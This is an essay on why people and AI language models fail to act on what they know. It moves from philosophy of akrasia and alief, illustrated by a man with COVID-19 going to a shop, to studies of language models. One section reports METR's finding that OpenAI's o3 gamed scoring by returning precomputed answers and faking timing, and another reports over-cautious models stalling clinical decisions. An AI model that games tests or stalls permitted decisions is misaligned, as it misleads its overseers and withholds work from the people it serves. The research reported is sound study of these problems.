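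1. If a person wants to do one thing more than another, and believes he is free to do either, he will do the one he wants more if he intentionally does either.
2. If he judges that one thing would be better than another, he wants to do it more.
3. People sometimes intentionally do what they judge to be worse.

The first two seem to rule out the third. Davidson keeps all three by separating two judgements that sound alike:

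- All things considered: given everything I know, staying in is better than going to the shop.
- Unconditional: staying in is better than going to the shop.

He explains the difference with an analogy from weather forecasting. A falling barometer makes rain likely, and a red sky in the evening makes it unlikely. Both signs can appear on the same day, so neither settles whether it will rain. Each statement only links one piece of evidence to a conclusion. An all-things-considered judgement links all the evidence to a conclusion, but drawing that conclusion is a further step. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a detective who sees that all the evidence points to Colonel Mustard but has not yet concluded that Mustard did it.

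On this account, Marek sees that everything he knows, taken together, favours staying in, but he does not go on to conclude that staying in is better. His unconditional judgement favours going to the shop, and he acts on it. He does not contradict himself, but he breaks a rule of rational conduct that Davidson calls the principle of continence: do what you judge best on the basis of all the relevant reasons you have. The chocolate gives him a reason to go, but he has no reason to act on it against the balance of his reasons.

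Akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgment, need not be caused by pleasure. Davidson imagines lying comfortably in bed and remembering that he has not brushed his teeth. He judges that, all things considered, it would be better to stay in bed, but he gets up and brushes them anyway. Someone who kept disinfecting her shopping in 2021 after concluding that it was a waste of time would be akratic in the same way.

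Many philosophers think Davidson's solution doesn't go far enough. Michael Bratman describes Sam, who is depressed and drinking wine although he has to get up early. When a friend objects, Sam replies, "I think it would be best to abstain. Still, I'm drinking." He seems to have drawn the unconditional conclusion and ignored it, which Davidson's first two claims rule out. Alfred Mele suggests that a nearby reward can motivate a person more strongly than they think it deserves. This keeps Socrates's observation about near pleasures but not his conclusion, because Marek could be strongly drawn to the chocolate and still judge its value correctly.

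Other critics deny that akrasia is always irrational. Suppose a woman with COVID-19 is convinced she must not leave her flat for any reason. She hears her elderly neighbour fall and runs to help, still thinking she is doing wrong. Her judgement had left out something important, so her action was better than her reasoning. Defenders of the traditional view reply that a person who ignores her own conclusion is still reasoning badly, even when the result is good.

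Richard Holton instead defines weakness of will as giving up a resolution too easily. A resolution, in his sense, is a plan a person makes to withstand temptations she expects. Marek's plan to stay in was presumably of this kind. If he decided on Wednesday that a quick trip was fine after all, he was weak-willed in Holton's sense. He was not akratic, because he no longer thought he should stay in. Holton and May later ran experiments on how people use the term and concluded, in *What in the world is weakness of will?*, that no single definition fits.

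### Acting without a judgement

All three diagnoses so far assume that Marek made some judgement about the trip. Gendler's *Alief and Belief* (2007) describes behaviour that bypasses judgement. She coined the word "alief" for a mental state in which something in a person's surroundings or thoughts sets off linked images, feelings and impulses.

One of Gendler's examples is a glass walkway about 4,000 feet above the floor of the Grand Canyon. Visitors must believe it will hold, or they wouldn't step onto it, but the drop still frightens them and makes them want to retreat. In another example, Gendler had left her wallet at home and borrowed cash from a friend. While thanking him and explaining that she didn't have her wallet, she searched her bag for it so she could put the money away. She hadn't forgotten where it was, since she was talking about it as she searched.

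Gendler identifies a belief by whether a person says it is true when asked, would bet on it and draws inferences from it. By those marks, Gendler believed that her wallet was at home, but her alief was tied to the feel of the money in her hand.

If Marek's trip was like this, seeing the shop at the hour he usually buys bread was enough to make him reach for his coat. This is a plausible explanation for why he got his coat, but a less plausible one for the whole trip, because a five-minute queue gives a person time to remember that he is ill.

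Aliefs may also explain why a crowded room does not alarm people who know that it should. Gendler cites experiments by the psychologist Paul Rozin in which people were reluctant to drink juice after someone had stirred a sterilised cockroach into it. The cockroach was harmless but looked disgusting. Air full of virus looks like any other air, so it presumably does not trigger the same reaction.

Philosophers disagree about whether alief is a separate kind of mental state. Kwong (2012) argues in *Resisting Aliefs* that ordinary beliefs and desires can explain many of Gendler's cases. Schwitzgebel objects to the sharp line between automatic responses and reasoned belief. When he starts parking in a new place, he soon walks there automatically, whereas many people would be slow to give up a considered political opinion in the face of good evidence.

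Ryle questioned a more basic assumption, that sensible conduct begins with thinking about a fact or a rule. In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), he distinguished knowing that something is true from knowing how to do something. Considering a rule is itself something people can do well or badly. If they always had to consider the right rule before acting intelligently, they would have to consider another rule before considering that one intelligently, and so on without end. People must therefore do some things intelligently without first thinking about a rule. Even following instructions takes practice and can go wrong, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle*.

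Staying indoors for ten days takes this kind of know-how. Marek has to order food before it runs out, put off a friend without offending her, and find something to do on the third evening. He could know a great deal about viruses and still be bad at these things.

But lacking a skill is different from having an unhelpful habit. Bäckström and Gustafsson stress that Ryle saw skill and mere habit as different in kind. Lowering the kitchen blind might stop a habit, but it would not teach Marek to plan his shopping.

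### Telling them apart

The four diagnoses lead to different predictions about Marek. The philosophers did not test their accounts this way, but the predictions in the table follow fairly naturally from them. The cue would be removed if he had lowered the blind on Wednesday evening and could not see the shop.

| What happened | A small payment for staying in | Regret afterwards | What he says when asked calmly | With the blind down |
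|---|---|---|---|---|
| He only half-believed he was a danger | Rarely enough | Only if something convinces him, such as a positive test | He should have stayed in, but he would not bet on having been a danger | He still goes |
| He thought the trip was worth it | Enough if he was nearly undecided | None, unless someone falls ill | He defends the trip | He still goes |
| He went against his judgement | Little effect, unless he gets it at once | Yes, even if nobody falls ill | He should have stayed in, and he knew it when he left | He may stay in |
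| He made no judgement | None, unless it reminds him | Annoyance at his absent-mindedness | He should have stayed in, and a question at the door would have stopped him | He probably stays in |

For the payment test, suppose Marek would pay £20 to avoid the trouble of staying in. If he counts the risk to others as an £18 loss, paying him £5 is enough to keep him at home. If he half-believes in the risk and counts it as a £4 loss, he needs more than £16.

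A man who fully believes in the risk but cares little about strangers would also need more than £16. To tell the two apart, we would have to look at choices that put Marek himself in danger. If he avoids sitting next to a coughing passenger on the bus, he believes that the virus spreads through the air.

Regret is a weaker test, because people may say they are sorry only because others expect it. The vaccination trials give better evidence, since they recorded what people did. The Swedes who were persuaded by a small payment were probably weighing the inconvenience, while the Californians who needed only a reminder had probably forgotten the booster. Weakness of will may matter more for isolating, which means resisting temptation for days, than for getting a booster, which takes one appointment.

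The same trip can also have several causes. Marek might set out by habit, remember at the door that he is ill, and then tell himself that five minutes can't do much harm. Albahari (2013), in *Alief or belief?*, takes a similar view of such conflicts in general and argues that whether to call the state behind them a belief depends on the context.

### Reasons that come afterwards

Even for someone who reasons perfectly, knowing how a disease spreads provides only one reason among several. A person who may be infectious and has run out of bread has a reason to go to the shop and a reason to stay away to protect the cashier. Davidson points out that there is no general formula for combining such reasons.

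People can also make a choice first and find reasons for it afterwards. Schwitzgebel calls it a truism of contemporary psychology that reasons are often only "window-dressing" for judgements reached in other ways. Some people in the British survey said they had gone out because their symptoms were only mild. That was probably true for some of them, but others may have wanted to go out and then noticed how mild their symptoms were.

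The four diagnoses are hard to tell apart because a person who has acted against his judgement can persuade himself that the trip was worthwhile. If Marek decides in the queue that his cough is nothing much, he is no longer going against his own judgement and escapes the charge of akrasia. The philosopher Alison McIntyre thinks it would be perverse to count this as an improvement. In her view, a person who gives in and admits that he is doing the wrong thing is usually more rational than one who talks himself into approving of it. The person who admits it also still has the judgement that might keep him at home the next day.

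However, people's reasoning is not always self-serving. The Americans who read made-up tables about masks and lockdowns did not favour their own party. Self-serving reasoning may be more common when people have something to excuse.

### Can a belief never guide action?

One reply to this discussion is that a belief that never guides action is hardly a belief. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* defends an action-based account of belief. The philosopher David Hunter, whom Schwitzgebel discusses, holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would achieve one's goals if it were true. On that view, if Marek always acted as if he were harmless, he would believe he was harmless, whatever he told his sister.

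Schwitzgebel sees the appeal of this but thinks it leaves out too much, because what a person says, concludes and argues for is also part of how he treats the world. Moore (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, contrasts Schwitzgebel's approach with "deep" accounts, on which a belief is whatever inner feature causes the pattern of behaviour. On those accounts, a person can have a belief without showing the behaviour, roughly as someone can have an infection without coughing.

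The reply is strongest when "never" is literally true, which is rare. One trip to the shop is weak evidence of what Marek believes if he also cancelled a visit to his grandmother and slept in a separate room from his partner. Beliefs also guide action only in combination with desires, as the example of the silent skater shows.

If Marek took no precautions for his grandmother or his partner, and did not even avoid other people's coughs, it would be hard to reject the reply that he does not really believe the disease spreads this way. He could still tick the right box on a questionnaire, but that is only one of the many things people tend to do when they believe something.

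## Do AI language models also know things they do not act on?

Marek's trip was hard to explain partly because asking him at the door what he believed might have stopped him from going. Researchers can avoid this problem with a language model, an AI system trained to continue text and usually trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. They can ask the model the question in one conversation and give it the choice in another. Nothing carries over between the two, so the question cannot influence the choice.

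Suppose Petra tells a chatbot that she woke up with a cough and asks for the quickest way to a party, and it gives her a bus route. In a new conversation, someone asks the same chatbot whether a person with a new cough should go to a crowded party in a small flat, and it answers that the person should stay at home because they may be infectious. This is a know-do gap, since the chatbot can produce the fact but did not apply it to Petra's request.

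When researchers say that a language model knows something, they usually mean that a test can detect the information, which leaves open whether the model understands it. They may ask the model directly, check the reasoning it writes before it acts, or look for the information in its internal activity. Then they observe what the model does when that information should guide a choice.

### Reading a model's internal activity

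A language model turns the text it receives into lists of numbers and recalculates them in a series of layers before it produces an answer. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, on these numbers. To build a probe that detects medical emergencies, for example, they run the model on cases that doctors have labelled dangerous or harmless, then find the weighting of the numbers that best separates the two groups.

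Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested Qwen 2.5 7B, a small language model by current standards, on 400 patient cases. Doctors had judged that 144 of them contained a hazard, such as a severe allergic reaction or a dangerous combination of drugs. The model's written answers caught 65 of these, or 45.1%. A probe of the model's internal activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%.

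AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen hazard a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case, so 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect.

Basu and colleagues report a gap of 53 percentage points between an AUROC and a share of hazards caught, but these figures measure different things. AUROC measures only how well a system ranks cases, while the share of hazards it catches also depends on how high a score must be to raise the alarm. A system that scores every hazard at 0.4 and every harmless case at 0.1, but raises the alarm only above 0.5, has an AUROC of 100% and catches no hazards.

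A fairer comparison would set the probe to raise as many false alarms as the model's answers did, which was 40 for 256 harmless cases, or 15.6%. AUROC is also the average share of hazards that the probe catches across all false-alarm rates from 0% to 100%. If the probe catches a share s of hazards at a false-alarm rate of 15.6%, it catches at most s at lower rates and at most 100% at higher ones. Therefore

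98.2% ≤ 15.6% × s + 84.4% × 100%

and s must be at least 88%. On this comparison the gap is still large, at 88% or more against 45%.

However, the 45% figure is probably too low. The researchers' software searched for key words and missed some answers that recommended urgent action in different words. A more lenient reading raised the figure to 72.9%, so the gap could be as small as about 16 points.

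The probe's score may also overstate what the model knows about medicine. Of the 144 hazards, 132 came from 200 cases written by a doctor, and only 12 came from 200 real patient messages. A probe that had learned only to tell the two sources apart would have an AUROC of about 83%. The probe did better than that, so it must have learned something else too. But it scored 95% even at the third of the model's 28 layers, so much of its score may come from the wording of the cases.

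A probe also shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. Similarly, a blood test can show that Petra is infected before she knows it.

### Stating the right answer and doing something else

Researchers don't need a probe when a model writes out its reasoning. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma 2, a family of Google models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on a bandit task, a game in which the model chooses among several buttons for 50 rounds. Each button gives a random reward around its own average, so a good player tries all of them before settling on one.

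With ten buttons, the two larger models tried only about six or seven on average, and the smallest tried four. The models' written reasoning about how to play was correct 87% of the time, but 64% of the actions that followed correct reasoning were greedy, meaning that the model pressed the button that had given the best results so far. Some of those presses may have been sensible, because that button is sometimes the best overall.

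*Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) tested whether models act on a judgement about someone else's honesty. The test is a game in which one of two options earns a point, and a source reports the result of each round. After round 4 the reports may reverse, either because the options have swapped or because the source has started to lie. A model cannot tell which from the reports alone, so the prompt includes a verified record of the true result of one round, and the rules state that a source that starts lying keeps lying.

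Later rounds introduce two new options, and the source reports that one pays and the other does not. If the source is lying, the right choice is the option it said does not pay. Nik Khah asked each model whether the source was honest and, in a separate prompt with the same history, which new option pays. The model had to answer each question with a single letter.

The three large models recognised a lying source 93% to 100% of the time. Even when they recognised that the source was lying, the two Qwen 2.5 models chose its recommended option more than 80% of the time, and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B did so 56% to 63% of the time.

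The models differ from a person who calls a salesman a crook and then buys from him, because the prompt about the new options did not include their earlier verdict. They had to work out again that the source was lying, reverse the source's report and answer, all without writing anything down. When the prompt stated what had happened to the source and the options, accuracy on the same question was about 99%. The models could act on this information when the prompt gave it to them, but they rarely worked it out unless asked.

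The models' verdicts also overstate how well they detect liars. The larger Qwen model called an honest source a liar 38% of the time even when nothing in the game had changed, so part of its success at catching liars came from suspecting sources too readily.

### Prompts that draw out different behaviour

One explanation for the gap is that a model's response depends heavily on what the prompt asks it to do. Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, collected science questions that contain a flaw. In one, Jake holds 561 clubs from a set of playing cards that starts with only 543 clubs. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, calculated an answer of 93. When the researchers asked whether the question had a problem, its answer was that nobody can take more cards than there are.

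The table shows how often three models recognised the flaw in a set of 1,000 such questions, depending on the prompt.

| Model | "Answer the question" | The same, with a hint that it may have problems | "Does the question have a problem?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10.8% | 40.1% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.0% | 24.5% | 90.8% |
| GPT-4 | 34.9% | 48.6% | 88.1% |

The right-hand column probably overstates what the models know. Every question in the set was flawed, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. KAP surveys that ask people to recognise true statements have a similar weakness. But the prompt also asked the models to explain the problem, and most of the explanations Ahn and colleagues print identify a real flaw.

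The researchers then compared 646 pairs of GPT-4's responses. In each pair, GPT-4 had found the problem when asked but ignored it when answering. In about 35% of the pairs, it went straight to the arithmetic without checking whether the situation was possible. In about 25%, it answered the part of the question that made sense, and in about 12%, it gave an answer that looked helpful instead of objecting.

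Ahn and colleagues also trained Qwen 2.5 72B to decide first whether to check a question or answer it, using the model's own answers and judgements about flawed questions. When they then asked it only to answer, the share of flaws it recognised rose from 10.8% to 67.8%. The training is unlikely to have taught it much new science, because the material came from the model itself. Its scores on two tests of ordinary questions hardly changed, which suggests that it had not simply started treating every question as flawed.

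### Information that does not reach the output

The information may instead exist inside the model without affecting what it produces. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave small models (3 to 8 billion parameters) multi-step arithmetic problems with a wrong result planted in an earlier step. Probes detected the planted error with an AUROC above 98%.

Sometimes the error led to a wrong final answer and sometimes the model recovered. The probe's score was almost useless for predicting which would happen, although one might expect a stronger signal when the models recovered if they had been using the information the probe found. When the researchers asked the models how confident they were, most ratings were either very high or very low, and the answers in both groups were wrong about equally often.

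Changing a model's internal activity is a more direct test. If the information a probe finds controls the answer, strengthening that information should correct the answer. Basu and colleagues tried this on the medical cases with several methods, some on Qwen 2.5 7B and others on Steerling-8B, a model designed to route its calculations through thousands of named medical concepts.

| Model | What the researchers changed | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
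|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | Switched off concepts linked to the hazard | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling-8B | Switched off randomly chosen concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Fixed 20 internal features linked to hazards at the level typical of correct detections | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Pushed one layer gently towards its pattern in correct detections | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
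| Qwen 2.5 7B | Made the same push ten times as strong | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Only the strong push did clearly more good than harm, and it left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected. On Steerling-8B, changing concepts related to the hazard worked no better than changing random ones. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers of Qwen compensate for a change in one layer. Alternatively, the probe may read information that the model never uses to write its answers. In either case, they suggest, a probe may be more useful for flagging cases for a human to check.

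### Training that rewards something else

A model can also learn to do one thing and describe another. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, gives examples from OpenAI's o3 model in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). When o3 was asked to write a fast program, it wrote one that found the correct answer the scoring software had already calculated, returned it, and interfered with the timing so that the program appeared to run almost instantly.

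METR then asked o3 whether its plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" all ten times. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its conduct was fine, so it wasn't admitting to whatever the researchers questioned.

Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on one task, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. It planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs even when the prompt described the task as helping scientists with work that had real consequences. METR admits that the scenario was contrived and that o3 might act differently if it believed the stakes were real.

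METR attributes this cheating to reinforcement learning, a kind of training that strengthens whatever earns a high score. If cheating sometimes earned o3 a high score, the training would have strengthened it. Other training taught the model to follow users' instructions and describe good conduct, but METR's tests probably resembled the scored tasks more. METR infers this from the model's behavior and did not observe the training.

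Cheating was rare on most tasks. METR found it in 0.7% of o3's runs on one collection of tasks, but it was more than 43 times as common on another, where the model could read the scoring code. METR knows of only one similar case among the people who tried its tasks, although it paid them more for better scores. But people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

*Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs*, a small follow-up on the forum LessWrong, compared o3 with four other models and found that o3 gamed tasks most, often even when the instructions forbade it. Claude Opus 4 gamed tasks less than Anthropic's earlier Claude 3.7, so newer models are not always worse.

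If training causes the gap, different rewards should be able to shrink it. Schmied and colleagues trained their Gemma models further with reinforcement learning, using rewards from the games. The models explored more and the gap narrowed, but they still did not explore as well as they could have.

### Does the gap shrink in newer models?

Most of these findings concern small or older models. Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and the Llama 3 models date from 2024, and GPT-4 is older. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on 2,005 decisions about cancer treatment, most of them from clinical guidelines. The models came out between June 2025 and April 2026 and included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

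Software searched for cases in which a model's reasoning mentioned the correct next step but its final decision was different. The rate ranged from 3.1% of decisions for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 9.1% for Qwen 3.6-Plus, and was highest in cautious models. In a typical case, the guideline allowed two or three treatments, and the model listed the right one but then requested more information instead of choosing a treatment.

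A low rate did not mean better judgement. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a small gap because it committed to a decision more readily than the seven more cautious models, but it recommended treatment unsafely or too early in 20.9% of the guideline decisions, compared with 4.2% to 7.7% for those models. Mentioning the right treatment among several is also weak evidence of knowing that it is the right one. The gap explains a small part of the errors, since Qwen 3.6-Plus got only 31.8% of the guideline decisions fully right.

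In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They tested 18 models on 1,076 tasks. Some tasks required outside tools, such as a weather service, for every part, others for only some parts, and others for none. With one prompt, they had the model list the tools it would need, without using any. With another, they had it carry out the task and recorded which tools it used.

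On the tasks that needed tools throughout, the ordinary version of Qwen3-235B, a large open model from 2025, listed the right tools but used the wrong ones, or none, in 43.87% of cases. In 1.29% of cases, it used the right tools but did not list them correctly. The researchers measure the gap as the difference between these two figures, 42.58 percentage points. For the reasoning version, the figures were 4.31% and 2.35%, a gap of 1.96 points.

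That improvement did not carry over to the other tasks. The table shows how often five models listed the right tools but then did not use exactly those.

| Model | Tools needed throughout | Tools needed for some parts | No tools needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, ordinary | 43.9% | 3.8% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 4.3% | 4.2% | 19.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, ordinary | 10.3% | 0.8% | 23.1% |
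| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | 6.1% | 13.4% | 42.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.4% | 57.3% | 45.5% |

A low figure can mean that the model knew little, because a model that judges better has more chances to show a gap between what it knows and what it does. The ordinary version of Qwen3-235B scored 3.8% on the mixed tasks because it listed the wrong tools in 96% of them, so it had hardly any correct judgements to act against.

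Better judgement is only part of the explanation, though. On tasks that needed no tools, the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it didn't need them more often than the ordinary version did (45% of the time compared with 29%), but it went without them less often (11% compared with 21%). Reasoning does not always help on tasks that need tools either. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had a gap of 44.51 points between judgement and action on those tasks.

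The newest models in the study, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4, date from about April 2026, so these results may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026. The errors measured are also milder than a missed medical emergency. GPT-5.5 judged correctly but acted wrongly in 57.3% of the mixed tasks, yet it completed 84.8% of the mixed tasks successfully. Even if all its failures were among that 57.3%, it still succeeded in at least 42% of the mixed tasks after judging correctly and using the wrong tools. Much of this model's gap was therefore like using a calculator for a sum one could do in one's head.

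## Does failing to act show a failure to understand?

The chatbot that gave Petra a bus route to the party could also explain why she should stay at home. Critics of language models often reason from lapses like this one:

1. Anyone who understands a fact acts on it when it matters.
2. The chatbot stated the fact and then acted against it.
3. Therefore the chatbot never understood the fact.

The conclusion follows if the first step is true, but that step would also imply that many doctors and nurses lack understanding. The American hospital staff who skipped hand cleaning on more than half of occasions would not understand that hands carry germs. Most of the Indian health-care providers knew to give oral rehydration salts for childhood diarrhoea but did not give them to the actors posing as fathers, so they would not understand the illness. When they are patients, Swedish doctors follow prescribing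 guidelines less often than other patients do, so they would understand medicine less well than those patients.

*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls this kind of mistake "anthropofabulation," which means scoring animals or machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. One such inflated idea is that people always act on what they know.

### How much a lapse reveals

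A more plausible view is that failing to act is some evidence, but not proof, that a person does not understand, because understanding makes the right action more likely. The more often people who understand also fail to act, the weaker that evidence is.

Suppose we think it equally likely that a nurse does or does not understand infection. Nurses who understand it skip hand cleaning 57% of the time, and nurses who don't skip it 80% of the time. If we see her skip it once, the chance that she understands is

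0.57 ÷ (0.57 + 0.80) = 42%

That is only slightly below the 50% we started with. Now imagine a machine that would fail only 2% of the time if it understood, and 80% of the time if it did not. After one failure, the chance that it understands is

0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.80) = 2%

Defenders of the original argument can reply that a language model resembles this machine. Human lapses have causes we recognise. Hand gel stings, Marek wanted chocolate, and villagers in Bangladesh saw neighbours without masks. A model has no skin or neighbours and doesn't get tired towards the end of a shift, so a lack of understanding looks like the best explanation for its lapses.

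### Potemkin understanding

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues developed this reply most fully in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). They argue that exams work for people, despite covering a tiny part of a subject, because people misunderstand things in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions can expose the mistake.

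The researchers call such a set of questions a keystone. Let f be someone's idea of a concept, which sorts every possible example into right or wrong, and let f\* be the correct idea. A set of questions S is a keystone if, for every idea f that people actually hold,

f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S implies that f = f\*

A model may have ideas that no person has, so it could answer every question in S correctly and still have the wrong concept. This is called potemkin understanding, after fake villages that were only façades. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then correctly identified that the word did not rhyme.

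Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The table shows how often the models then failed to use the concepts they had defined correctly.

| Task | All seven models | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether an example fits the concept | 28% | 24% | 33% |
| Write an example | 40% | 23% | 62% |
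| Edit an example so that it fits or no longer fits | 40% | 29% | 52% |

The researchers doubled the rate for the first task so that 1 would mean guessing, which gave the published figure of 0.55. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on LessWrong, objects that doubling makes the numbers look bigger. It then halves the figures for all three tasks, although the researchers had doubled only the first.

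These results support the reply better than most lapses do, because the models gained nothing by answering wrongly. They also matter outside the laboratory. According to MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people*, people guess what else a model can do as they would for a person, and larger models can mislead them.

### Can people define what they cannot use?

The researchers judged from examples, without testing any people, that people who understood the concepts would not make the same mistakes. The LessWrong post disputes that judgement because students often memorise definitions for an exam but cannot apply them.

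Pandemic research supports the post on this point. Lammers and colleagues told Americans how fast cases were doubling, but many did not work out on their own what that implied. The party host who shut his windows could have passed a knowledge, attitudes and practices (KAP) survey.

Mancoridis and colleagues tried a stricter initial test of understanding, in which a model also had to judge several examples correctly. Later answers were only modestly better with this test. However, they then counted a model as understanding a concept only if it got all ten further questions right. Someone who answers 90% of such questions correctly would get all ten right only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

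Models also contradicted themselves in two tests. In one, a model wrote an example of a concept, then judged in a separate query whether it was an example of that concept. The two answers conflicted in 11% of cases. In the other, a model answered questions it had written, then marked those answers along with some deliberately wrong ones. Its marks were incorrect in 31% of cases.

The researchers call this second result a lower bound on misunderstanding, because either a wrong answer or a wrong mark shows that the model misunderstood something. But a careless slip by someone who understood would produce the same result. The two tests also differ on which models understand least. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 contradicted their own examples most often, yet had two of the three lowest failure rates when marking their own answers. All the models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures are weak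 evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows, from performance, what the speaker does on a particular occasion. A native English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim".

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), Firestone argued that researchers should apply the same distinction to machines. He wrote mainly about systems that recognise images, and he drew his method from studies of infants and animals. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. But when psychologists showed them objects that seemed to float, the babies stared for longer, as if surprised, so they knew more about gravity than their handling of toys showed.

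Removing an obstacle can also confirm a difference in ability. Chimpanzees cannot pronounce English, so researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim among people who used sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never learned its grammar, which strengthened the evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

Language models can also fail a task for reasons other than a lack of understanding. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) gives the example of a model that receives the word "strawberry" in three chunks, "str", "aw" and "berry". If it miscounts the letters, its problem is closer to poor eyesight than to poor reasoning. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model that cannot answer in the format a test requires may still assign a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong one. In studies that compare people with models, people also often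 get instructions and practice rounds that the models do not.

Researchers often ignore the distinction between competence and performance. *Representation in large language models* (2025) notes that they tend to take good scores as proof of competence and bad scores as proof that it is missing.

In tests of reasoning about other minds, the gap between recognising and applying depends heavily on the choice of questions. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), a Llama model recognised a character's state of mind 99.4% of the time, but was right only 27.5% of the time when it had to use that information to predict or judge behaviour. The researchers recovered part of the lost accuracy, so the model probably already had some of the ability. On a second set of questions, the gaps between recognising and applying were under 9 points. On a third, a Qwen model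 did 7.3 points better at following how states of mind change than at identifying them.

*Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) takes the opposite view. People struggle with sentences such as "The dog that the cat that the boy fed scratched barked" because they run out of memory, and they do better with more time. The paper finds no reason to think that more time or memory would change how current models handle such sentences, and so no meaningful split between the models' competence and performance. That may be right about grammar in the models of early 2025, but it is less convincing for other tasks, since letting models reason at length narrowed some of their gaps in using tools and widened others.

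### What a fair comparison would need

Firestone recommends giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, and adapting tasks to suit each. For the know-do gap, that means matching how researchers measure knowledge and conduct, and the rewards at stake.

Asking a model a direct question is like asking a person a survey question. Both should include false statements, so that agreeing with everything does not earn full marks. Researchers can question a model in one conversation and observe its choice in another, so that the question does not influence the choice. With people, they would have to question one randomly chosen group and observe another.

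Observing behavior is like setting a task in which the fact matters but nobody mentions it. Petra and the chatbot are not comparable here, because the chatbot was not going to a party. A closer human comparison is a clerk at a bus information desk who has a few seconds to answer a message from a stranger with a cough. Many clerks would probably just send the route, and nobody would conclude that they did not know how infections spread. A fair test would count how many clerks did this.

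Rewards for people are harder to match in models. Researchers can offer a model points in a prompt, as they might offer a person money, but the rewards it received in training probably matter more. Training rewards are more like the tickets for hand washing in West Bengal than the Swedish vaccine payments, because they strengthen behaviour that can continue after the rewards stop. METR offers this kind of explanation for why o3 cheated on programming tasks. Models' lapses can therefore have recognisable causes too, which weakens the reply that a lack of understanding is the only explanation left.

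But the match is incomplete. A payment gives a person something to weigh against what she would lose, and she can refuse it, whereas training changes how a model responds before any particular choice arises. A model also cannot catch the disease or lose wages by staying at home. Two of the four explanations for Marek's trip, that he half-believed the risk or that he acted without making a judgement, could apply to a model fairly easily. The other two, that he decided the trip was worth it or that he gave in to temptation, require wanting something, and it is unclear whether a model wants anything.

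A thousand answers from one model also vary much less than answers from 1,000 people, who have lived different lives. In an experiment in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), copies of a model estimated how common a choice was in their own group. The copies had chosen so similarly that their estimates were 3.8 to 18.5 points too low, whereas people usually overestimate.

Asking people about different cases tests their understanding better than observing a single lapse. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) argues that understanding matters because it lets people apply a skill in new and imagined situations. Someone who understands why an indoor party is risky should be able to say how the risk would change if the host moved it to the garden or the guests were singing. Researchers can ask nurses, bus clerks and chatbots such questions, then check whether their behaviour also changes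 with the case.

### Expecting people to be rational

Assuming that people will act on what they understand also leads to bad predictions about them. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, tested models from 2024 on 9,831 choices between gambles that real people had also made. A typical choice might be between a sure $4 and a 50% chance of $10. The gamble is worth $5 on average, so someone who maximises expected value takes it, but many people prefer the sure money.

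When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what a person would choose, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the option of higher expected value, while people's actual choices correlated at only 0.48. When asked to predict what monkeys would choose, GPT-4o came closer to what people had chosen.

People make a similar mistake about one another. In a second task, the models and a group of people each inferred someone's preferences from that person's choices. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with the people's. Both sets of inferences fitted the assumption that others choose rationally, although people often do not. A customer who sees Marek coughing in the queue may likewise conclude that he does not know how the disease spreads or does not care, when he may know and care but have gone out anyway.

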